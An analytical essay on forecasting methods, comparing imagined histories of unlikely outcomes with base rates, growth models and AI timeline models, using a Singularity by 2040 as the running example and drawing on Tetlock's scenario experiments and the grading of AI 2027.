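Koehler and Tversky confirmed experimentally that describing the parts of an outcome raises its judged probability, and that describing the parts of the alternative lowers it. They also found that when people judge only two outcomes, the two probabilities generally add up to 100%. The forecaster in the example, who has moved from 30% to 46%, will therefore give a Singularity 54%, and the total will still be 100%. Checking the total can reveal this distortion only if the forecaster has judged three or more possibilities separately.

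The distortion was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask "In how many of 100 worlds like ours does this happen?" However, it is hard to picture 100 worlds where people built large AI models in 2026.

Later research has mostly agreed. Karmarkar (2022) reports that listing the causes of an outcome generally makes people think it more likely. But the paper also cites a 2004 finding by Steven Sloman and colleagues that listing *untypical* examples could lower the judged probability, apparently because people thought about weak cases and neglected the strong ones. A forecaster who writes only bizarre histories may therefore underestimate the outcome.

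### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested full scenario exercises on experts and described the results in the seventh chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had already found that experts who combined many smaller ideas and doubted grand theories forecast better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs. He thought imagining a wider range of futures might make the hedgehogs more like the foxes.

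In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up, conducted when Quebec's separatists were seeking independence. The experts first judged the basic question, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave a probability to each of many more detailed futures, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of ill feeling.

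| Stage of the exercise | Total of the probabilities |
|---|---|
| Basic question | 1.00 |
| Detailed futures, all experts | 1.58 |
| Detailed futures, foxes | 2.09 |

The foxes' probabilities therefore added up to 209%, even though only one of the futures could happen. Tetlock's explanation, quoted in Bryan Caplan's review for the economics site Econlib, is that as the stories get more specific, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Tetlock found the same kind of error in a similar exercise on the future of the Japanese economy.

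LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that imagining a future raised experts' estimates of its probability more than it raised those of people from other fields. The effect was also larger for futures that involved change than for those in which things stayed the same. Caplan reports that foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected. They probably knew enough to make every route to a future believable and were open-minded enough to take each one seriously. Many hedgehogs dismissed the odder futures.

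Tetlock then had the experts adjust their probabilities until they added up to 1. The hedgehogs mostly returned to their original estimates. The foxes moved towards the proportions they had given in the exercise, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fox first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After the exercise, the fox's probabilities for the various break-ups add up to 130%, and those for the various ways of staying together add up to 79%, for a total of 209%. Dividing by that total gives a break-up a probability of 130 / 209, or 62%. The probabilities now add up to 100%, but the fox's estimate of a break-up has roughly tripled. The bias remains after rescaling because it was larger for some futures than for others.

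The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on totals. LeCompte calls it limited, and it comes from exercises on only two countries. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected the separatists' proposal by about one percentage point. If a few more had voted yes, the experts' decision to raise their estimates after the exercise might look like good judgment today. But a total of 209% would have been wrong whatever happened.

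A later forecasting tournament shows that one surprise can reverse a ranking. In September 2011 forecasters estimated whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers counted this as such a confrontation. Specially trained teams got an average Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams did better on most other questions.

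### Are scenarios meant as predictions?

According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer and Pherson replied to Tetlock that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may encounter, rather than to predict. Kahn had given his critics much the same answer decades earlier.

Imagining an outcome can change people's expectations even when they aren't trying to predict anything, as it did with Carroll's students. Policymakers who read a vivid account of a coup will form some idea of how likely it is, whether or not the analyst gives them a number. A paper that only sets out four futures can still reasonably be defended on the grounds that it makes no predictions, but a forecaster who writes a history to improve a forecast can't use that defence.

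Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set limits on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating that probability. Their distinction seems right, and it means a forecaster needs another source for the estimate.

### Explaining a different outcome

If explaining one outcome makes it seem likelier, explaining another might counteract the effect. Earlier experiments had shown that explaining the opposite outcome helps. Hirt and Markman ran three experiments to test whether explaining other alternatives would help too. Participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes, then judged what was likely to happen.

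People who explain two outcomes might split the difference between them, or explaining the second might prompt them to think the whole question through again. Hirt and Markman give the example of a pupil who moves from special education into an ordinary class, and whose marks might improve, stay the same or get worse. If people split the difference, those who explain both an improvement and no change should end up more hopeful than those who explain both a decline and no change. If they think the question through again, both groups should reach similar conclusions.

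The experiments supported the second account. Explaining two outcomes reduced the bias even when the outcomes were not opposites, and participants seemed to consider other possibilities they had not been asked about. The third experiment showed that the alternative has to seem plausible. An analyst who balances a careful history of a stall with an implausible one about a Singularity will probably get little benefit.

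The order in which people consider outcomes may also matter. Koriat and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which people listed reasons why an event might happen and reasons why it might not. The side they considered first had more influence on their forecasts. This suggests writing the history of the expected future first, though most people doing this exercise would want to start with an unlikely one.

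Koriat and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. Their students still overestimated a word's popularity even after tasks that made them consider other words. The researchers argue that each new answer changes how people see the question, so that each seems convincing in turn and does little to weaken the others.

Tetlock's foxes considered many alternatives but judged all of them too likely. Hirt and Markman's participants had to place their forecasts on a single scale, where moving towards one outcome meant moving away from another. Writing rival histories is therefore more likely to help if the forecaster also has to divide a fixed total of probability among them.

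### Training forecasters to use scenarios

The best evidence that people can learn to do this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped lead in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

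In the tournament's first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to come up with more possible futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. Tetlock had found much the same faults. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extend trends with care and avoid overconfidence.

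Over the following months, both courses improved accuracy on the first year's 85 questions, probability training more than scenario training. Mellers and colleagues also give raw Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The table shows a simple average of these scores across people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and teams.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
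|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Lower scores are better. On these averages, scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when forecasters had little news to go on. By the middle of a question's forecasting period, its advantage had almost disappeared, while the advantage of probability training lasted.

It is more certain that training helped than that one course worked better than the other. A later analysis by the project covered 384 first-year forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions. Compared with no training, scenario training improved their scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which is no real difference. From the second year, the project taught the two together.

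In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who said they had used comparison classes (reference classes) tended to be more accurate. Using principles from political science, such as watching for wildcard scenarios, was not associated with greater accuracy. The project adjusted for question difficulty, but forecasters chose which principles to use, so the difference may have arisen because careful people used comparison classes more often.

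None of this directly tests writing retrospectives. Nobody in the scenario group had to assume an unlikely outcome and spend an afternoon explaining it. The training also combined several lessons, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from making probabilities add up to 100%. The experiment does show that imagining more futures need not ruin a forecast if people also know the usual mistakes.

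Most of the tournament questions were also about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, whereas this exercise is for unlikely outcomes. Errors in very small probabilities barely change a Brier score. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the error adds 2(*q* − *p*)² to the forecaster's expected score. For the invented fox who moved from 20% to 62%, with 20% as the true chance, the addition is 2 × 0.42², or about 0.35, which is easy to notice. If the true chance of a suspension of relations was 0.14% and a forecaster said 0.47%, the addition is about 0.00002. No tournament could detect that, although the forecaster's estimate is more than three times the true risk, and for a nuclear war or a pandemic a threefold error could matter a great deal.

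### A working rule

These results suggest a rule with four parts. Nobody has tested the full rule on retrospectives, but each part addresses an error that appeared in the experiments.

1. **Record a probability before writing anything.** Give one to every outcome, including "something else", with the date and the main reasons. Memory is a poor substitute, because many of Tetlock's experts later recalled giving higher probabilities to events that had happened than they really had.
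2. **Write rival histories.** The expected future should come first and get at least as much detail and care as the unlikely one. If the unlikely outcome gets four histories and the expected one gets a paragraph, the comparison is already unfair.
3. **Force the total to 100%.** Dividing 100 counters among the outcomes makes it impossible to believe in all of them at once. The result is a check for contradictions, and should not replace the recorded probability, since Tetlock's foxes became less accurate when they relied on adjusted numbers.
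4. **Move the recorded probability only for evidence.** A new fact counts, and so does an indicator that has appeared or missed its deadline. The feeling that the story hangs together does not.

The last part needs care, because a forecaster may have already had the relevant facts in mind when recording a probability. The votes against data centres fit the history in which AI progress flattens, but a forecaster who knew about them by then has already counted them, and has no reason to count them again after finding them in the story.

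Sometimes, though, writing a history does reveal a cause that the forecaster had overlooked, as the forecasters in Istanbul may have overlooked Poland. Finding such causes is the main benefit of the exercise. The forecaster should estimate how likely the cause is and how often it would change the result, then spend as long looking for overlooked causes that would favor the opposite result.

Suppose someone has recorded a 60% chance of a Singularity by 2040, a 35% chance of none, and a 5% chance of a global catastrophe first. While writing, they realise they had never considered an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. They give such an agreement a 20% chance and think it would halve the chance of a Singularity. The chance of a Singularity therefore falls by 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 percentage points, and the chance of none rises from 35% to 41%. If an equally careful search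 then finds an overlooked cause that would bring about a Singularity, some of those points should move back.

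## How the exercise compares with base rates and models

A forecaster who follows the working rule records a probability before writing any history. The histories don't supply this number, so it usually comes from base rates or models. For example, the simplest base rate puts the probability of no Singularity by the end of 2040 at about 84%, while one of the most detailed models of AI progress implies less than 50% if developers go as fast as they can.

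### Seventy years without a Singularity

Researchers have worked on AI under that name since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and no Singularity has occurred in those 70 years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what a record like this implies about the future, using the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow as his example.

Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of bringing a Singularity, and that before looking at the record we treat all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* years in a row without the event, averaged over those values, is

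∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

The chance of *n* + *m* such years is 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more years without the event after *n* years without it:

P(m more | n so far) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With *m* = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession. There are 14 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2040, so the chance of no Singularity is 71/85, or about 84%. Counting months instead of years gives 83%.

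On this count, the outcome Vinge called unlikely is more likely than not. When he gave his talk in 1993, 37 years had passed since Dartmouth and 37 remained until the end of 2030, so the rule would have given a 51% chance (38/75) of no Singularity by the end of his range. Today it gives 95% (71/75).

With no years on record, the rule gives a 50% chance of a Singularity in the first year, which hardly anyone at Dartmouth would have accepted. A forecaster who would have started at 1% can add 98 imaginary years without the event to the record, because the rule takes that long to reach a yearly chance of 1%. This raises the chance of no Singularity by 2040 to 169/183, or 92%.

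A more serious problem is the assumption that all years are alike. The rule counts 1974, when governments were cutting spending on AI research, the same as 2026.

### What to count

Choosing a different reference class changes the answer far more than adjusting the starting point does:

| What the forecaster counts | Chance of no Singularity by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| Years since Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines | 85% |
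| Years since the Dartmouth workshop | 84% |
| Years since Vinge's 1993 talk | 71% |
| Years since a neural network won the 2012 image-recognition contest | 52% |
| Research effort since 1956, if it grows 5% a year | 50% |
| Research effort since 1956, if it grows 10% a year | 26% |
| Research effort since 1956, if it grows 20% a year | 8% |

The last three rows apply Laplace's rule to units of work. If the first year's effort is one unit, and effort has grown and continues to grow by 10% a year, the total is about 7,900 units by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by the end of 2040. Dividing the first total by the second gives 26%. At that rate, researchers will do almost three times as much work in the next 14 years as in the past 70, so most of the chances to succeed are still ahead.

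If effort stayed at its 2026 level instead, the 26% would rise to 44%. If investors stopped paying, it would rise further. The calculation therefore depends on a forecast of effort, the subject of the histories of a crash and a ban.

Effort also has no agreed unit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that the computing power behind AI development will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If a forecaster measured effort by computing power, and computing power had always grown at that rate, the chance of no Singularity would fall to about 6% by the end of 2029. That seems far too low, since doubling the number of chips does not double the number of good ideas.

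Someone could also count past predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found many that had failed. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 50 years. Only the remaining 42%, who expected to wait more than 50 years, were right.

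This record supports doubting anyone who names an early date, but less strongly than people often suppose. Muehlhauser found that later writers exaggerated the early hype. For example, Herbert Simon is famous for predicting in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services.

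Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem, and no formula solves it. Counting effort is probably better than counting years, because discoveries come from work. But counting years requires no guess about growth, and it is a useful check on people who have talked themselves into certainty. The 84% is a reasonable starting point, but a forecaster should be fairly willing to abandon it.

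### A formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Models try to describe what produces an event, so they can take account of change that a count of years ignores. They can also be spectacularly wrong. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this formula to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The actual population on that date, Friday, 13 November 2026, was a little over eight billion.

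Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls the exact day mostly a joke but takes the reasoning behind the curve seriously. Each person has some chance of making a discovery, and discoveries let the same land feed more people. A larger population therefore grows at a faster rate:

(1/N) × dN/dt = kN

The solution is N = 1 / [k(t₀ − t)], which is almost exactly von Foerster's formula. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

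| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

Growth slowed as people became richer and chose to have fewer children. In the equation, the growth rate depends only on how many people are alive, not on how many children couples want. A growing population must therefore always grow faster, so no value of *k* could have reproduced the slowdown.

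Anyone who watched only the total would have thought the formula sound for more than thirty years, since the world still had more people than it implied in 1990. The growth rate gave a much earlier warning. It peaked in the 1960s and dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. (Alexander puts the break at 1961, which seems early on these figures.)

The same feedback appears in arguments for a Singularity. According to Alexander, the world economy doubled faster and faster for thousands of years, in a pattern that pointed to a Singularity in the early twenty-first century. The doubling time stopped shrinking in about 1960, when population growth no longer supplied ever more inventors. He suggests that AI could restart the process, because money could buy artificial researchers, whose discoveries would make more money. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI will be able to do research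 well, and whether it will is much of what the forecaster wants to know.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette returned to such curves in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001). They found that population and economic output both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took the 1970 peak in population growth as a sign that the change to a new regime had already begun. Their singularity is the point at which a curve breaks down, and it need not involve superhuman machines. If it did, the range would start in 2042, which would count against a Singularity by 2040. But the model deserves little weight, because growth figures can hardly refute a theory if both faster and slower growth count as support for it.

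### Models of AI research

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is among the most detailed attempts to forecast superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the group that built it. The model has three stages:

1. AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company.
2. AI becomes as good as the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the group calls research taste.
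3. AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The inputs include computing power, the number of human researchers, how fast AI improves at each skill, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The group runs the model many times with different values to get a range of dates. The group says that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

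The weakest assumption in the first version concerned METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Nobody knows whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR found that changing this one parameter, out of 33, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simplified version needs only three numbers, and anyone can check it by hand. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 for full automation, and five months for the amount above 1 to double. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19:

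log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings
4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of spring 2028. If uplift today were only 1.2, the date would move to spring 2029. If uplift were 2 but each doubling took a year, the date would be late 2030.

The doubling time is now the weakest input. It rests largely on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped them up. The estimated speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the first figure was the median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second was an average from a later survey, so they are not strictly comparable. People also judge their own speedup badly. In a METR trial of tools from early 2025, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kokotajlo partly allowed for these problems by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

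The dates for superintelligence are later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the group's new forecast was 2034. If that is the median, the model's chance of no superintelligence by 2040 is below 50%. Kokotajlo put the chance of still having no artificial general intelligence in 2050 at 6%.

These figures don't quite answer the question, because since August the group has explicitly assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of no Singularity by 2040 at full speed, and a 20% chance that governments or investors stop the work until after 2040. The overall chance of no Singularity by 2040 is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The model can help the forecaster estimate the 30% but not the 20%.

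METR's simpler model has eight parameters. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks in AI research almost instantly, and people still have to do the rest, human researchers get through their work 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when *f* is 50% and a hundred times as fast when it is 99%. The model assumes that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and in its median run *f* passes 99% in late 2032. The parameter that delays that date most is how much AI has to improve to automate each further share of the work. Raising *f* from 50% to 73% could require AI to improve anywhere from 4-fold to 67-fold.

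METR concludes that any sensible model will predict that AI outperforms human researchers by the end of 2035, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Those two exceptions cover three of the four no-Singularity histories. In the fourth, AI stays poor at work that nobody can check. That history depends on research taste, which is not a separate skill in the simpler model.

Models like these have hardly any track record. METR considers a test on earlier data infeasible because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The forecasts have also changed a good deal. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it had improved the model. The earlier version ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo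 then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Publishing such revisions is honest and gives readers a fair idea of how large the next one might be.

The group thinks older forecasts based on computing power have done surprisingly well. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. It is too early to check Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 or Shane Legg's 50% chance by 2028. Those two forecasts look good mainly because many forecasters now agree with them, and those forecasters could be wrong too.

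### A 25-year test on slow events

Base rates and expert judgement have a longer record. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 forecasters also predicted which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. All the forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecast period ended in 2022.

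The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts on a scale from 0 to 1. The same forecasts would score twice as high on the version that runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| The base rate for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecasts had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated them from what happened in the following years, when 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. People's forecasts were still more accurate. A base rate assigns Sweden and Pakistan the same probability, whereas the nuclear experts gave an average of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Expertise made no difference on the border questions.

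This is better evidence for long-range judgement than most people would have expected, but it comes from only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly.

They also had to choose a reference class. They asked about 21 possible nuclear powers each time, including Iran, Brazil and Japan, and left out places like Iceland and Fiji. If they had asked about 200 countries, the same five changes would have given a base rate of about 1% instead of 12%.

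A forecaster who asks about the Singularity has only one case, so they can't distinguish between cases as they could between Sweden and Pakistan. The study's question about nuclear war is a closer match. By the end of 1997, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 52 years, and Laplace's rule would have given a 32% chance of another use in the next 25 years. Non-experts gave 18% on average and proliferation experts gave 11%. No nuclear war followed, so the experts scored best and the rule would have scored worst. If a single weapon had gone off over a city, that order would have been reversed.

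### Two stories that their authors thought likely

Detailed stories about AI also have a short track record. In 2019, Kokotajlo wrote in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that thinking through a detailed scenario and then judging how plausible it feels is "unpromising" when used by itself. Two years later he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026, which he says came almost entirely from intuition.

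Kokotajlo's story did remarkably well for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to become popular, training runs to become very expensive and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Several dates were wrong. The export restrictions came in late 2022, about two years earlier than in the story, and an AI program played the board game Diplomacy at a high level that same year, which the story had predicted for 2025. The great wave of AI propaganda he described did not happen.

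In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Alexander, who helped write it, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time". He is right to attribute some of the success of *What 2026 Looks Like* to luck, because many people publish stories about the future and readers remember the ones that came true.

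The group marked its own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

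Ordinary numerical forecasts made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which respondents predicted a top score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025. The actual top score was 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. The story's coding forecast was further off than the survey's, but its revenue forecast was closer. Two subjects are too few to show which method is more accurate.

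The group summarised its grades as the speed of events relative to the story, which it put at about 65% in February 2026 and 70–90% in August. At 75%, something that the story places twelve months ahead would take sixteen months. The result depends on how the graders combine the predictions. In February, averaging the categories gave about 65%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions, 7 of which concerned computing power, gave 75%. One measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, was at either 66% or 104% of the expected pace, because the group had originally published a graph with an error.

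A pace is also meaningful only if the story has the right events in the right order. In *AI 2027*, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for chips. The group admits that this seems not to have happened, and a percentage can't show whether it is late or will never happen. Readers found other gaps, and one complained that the graders had reported a lead of up to two months without saying which company was ahead.

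Kokotajlo wrote both stories as likely futures. Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. The record therefore shows that a well-informed person can get many details of an expected future right. It is not evidence about this exercise, in which the writer assumes an outcome they think unlikely and explains how it came about. Nobody has graded a collection of such histories.

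### Which method suits which task

| Task | Base rates | Models | Histories of an unlikely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a probability | Best when there are many similar cases | Useful, but usually conditional | No help |
| Finding omitted causes | No help | Weak | Best |
| Handling events without precedent | Very sensitive to the reference class | Very sensitive to untested inputs | Can describe them, but makes them seem likelier |
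| Being scored | Easy | Easy, but slow | Only through dated indicators |
| Cost | Minutes | Days to years | About an afternoon each |

To estimate a probability, a forecaster should start with a base rate and adjust it for stated reasons. On the Singularity, the 84% from counting years and the invented 44% from adjusting a model are so far apart that any estimate between them is defensible. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, which is about whether the next 14 years will resemble the last 70. The histories cannot narrow the range, and Tetlock's scenario experiments suggest that using them to try would make the estimate worse.

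These histories are much better at finding what a model has left out. A demographer in 1960 who had to explain why the world would have fewer than nine billion people on 13 November 2026 would probably have started with famine and nuclear war. But families in France had been getting smaller since about 1800, and American regulators had approved the contraceptive pill that May, so a second or third history could well have reached the true cause, falling birth rates. This is easy to say with hindsight, but the evidence was available, and the formula gave nobody a reason to look for it. The demographer could not have learned from the history how fast birth rates would fall. A model with a term for family size would have been far more useful for that.

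No method does well on events without precedent. Laplace's rule at least produces a number, but it depends mostly on what the forecaster chose to count. A model replaces that choice with more assumptions that people can examine one at a time, which is an advantage when critics such as METR do so.

Methods that give numerical forecasts on many questions are the easiest to score, but the 2040 question resolves only once. If no Singularity comes, a forecast that gave that outcome 84% gets a Brier score of 0.05 on the 0-to-2 scale, and one that gave it 44% gets 0.63. If one does come, the scores are 1.41 and 0.39. Either result would leave us unsure which forecaster had used the better method.

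For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one person gives a nuclear war a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it breaks out. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, their penalties are 0.81 and 0.98, which are close together. On the logarithmic score, their penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, so the person who gave the war a tenth of the probability gets twice the penalty. This makes the logarithmic score suitable for anyone who uses the exercise on unlikely but very harmful outcomes.

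METR's model took about 15 hours to build and write up. Several people at the AI Futures Project maintain a much larger model, and they have had to replace its central measure within a year. The forecasters of 1997 considered 21 possible nuclear powers in about an hour. Applying Laplace's rule takes a minute, but deciding what to count should take most of an hour.

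## Joining the stories to numerical forecasts

Histories help forecasters find causes but cannot supply probabilities, while numerical forecasters do best on narrow questions about the near future. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining the two methods. Planners write scenarios to set out the range of possible futures, and forecasters then estimate the chances of near-term events that would show which of those futures is approaching.

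### Question clusters

Their example starts from four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. A government can hardly prepare for all four, and nobody can usefully forecast 2050 directly. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. (Tetlock's later 25-year results on nuclear weapons and borders were more encouraging, but those subjects change slowly.)

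The analyst writes a question cluster, a set of short-term questions whose answers would make a scenario seem more or less likely. For a scenario in which China triumphs, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. They also suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

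Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The questions should also differ from one another, so that the conclusion cannot rest on a single misleading sign.

A good list of indicators already has most of these properties. A cluster adds a forecast for each indicator, so the analyst doesn't have to wait for the event. If forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy has a warning before anything has happened. Scoblic and Tetlock thought this was the most important advantage of their method, and it probably is if the forecasters are good.

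The sample questions are less convincing. China's economy had last grown by more than 10% in 2010, and in 2023 it grew by about 5%. Almost everyone could have predicted the answer, so they would have learned almost nothing from it. A threshold of 5% or 6% would have been much more useful than 10%.

### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

Foretell, a public forecasting site run by a Georgetown University think tank, began to put the proposal into practice, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022). The site later became part of that initiative. In 2026 RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published a fuller method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman. The method has five steps, illustrated here with an invented energy ministry that must decide how many power stations to approve for data centres.

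1. **Scope.** The project's managers agree on the topic, aims and time frame with the people who will use the results. The ministry wants to know about demand up to 2040, and it must decide by 2029.
2. **Scenarios and questions.** Experts write the scenarios, one of which might be the history in which investors stop paying for AI. They break each scenario into drivers, which push the issue directly (money for data centres), and sub-drivers (access to borrowing). Under these come signals that somebody can measure, such as the value of bonds that the largest cloud companies issue in a year. The team turns the signals into questions with definite answers and keeps those with the highest value of information, a measure of how much an answer would change the forecast.
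3. **Map.** The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers. A map with nine questions about borrowing and none about local opposition to data centres would show the ministry what it had missed.
4. **Feedback and tracking.** As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising answer is a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind them.
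5. **Briefing and repetition.** The team briefs the decision-makers in time for their planning cycle, then starts again.

The fourth step requires some arithmetic. Suppose the ministry gives the crash scenario a 10% chance, and that one question is as good a sign of it as the Kiev newspaper was of the Soviet collapse. A "yes" would then triple the odds, raising the probability to 25%, and a "no" would lower it to 5.3%. If forecasters now double their estimate of a "yes" from 24% to 48%, the probability of the crash becomes

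0.48 × 25% + 0.52 × 5.3% ≈ 15%

This assumes that the news that changed the forecasts affects the crash scenario only through this question. If the forecasters had read that a large lender was failing, the ministry should probably raise its estimate above 15%. When the question resolves "yes", the ministry should raise its estimate to 25%. Tripling the odds from 15% would give 34% and count some of the evidence twice.

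### Whether the combination works

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which Integrated Strategic Forecasting led to better decisions or forecasts than scenarios or forecasts alone. The three writers describe the approach as exploratory. Forecasting by itself has a stronger record. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournament scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But those forecasters were given their questions, so their success is little evidence of whether scenarios are a good source of questions.

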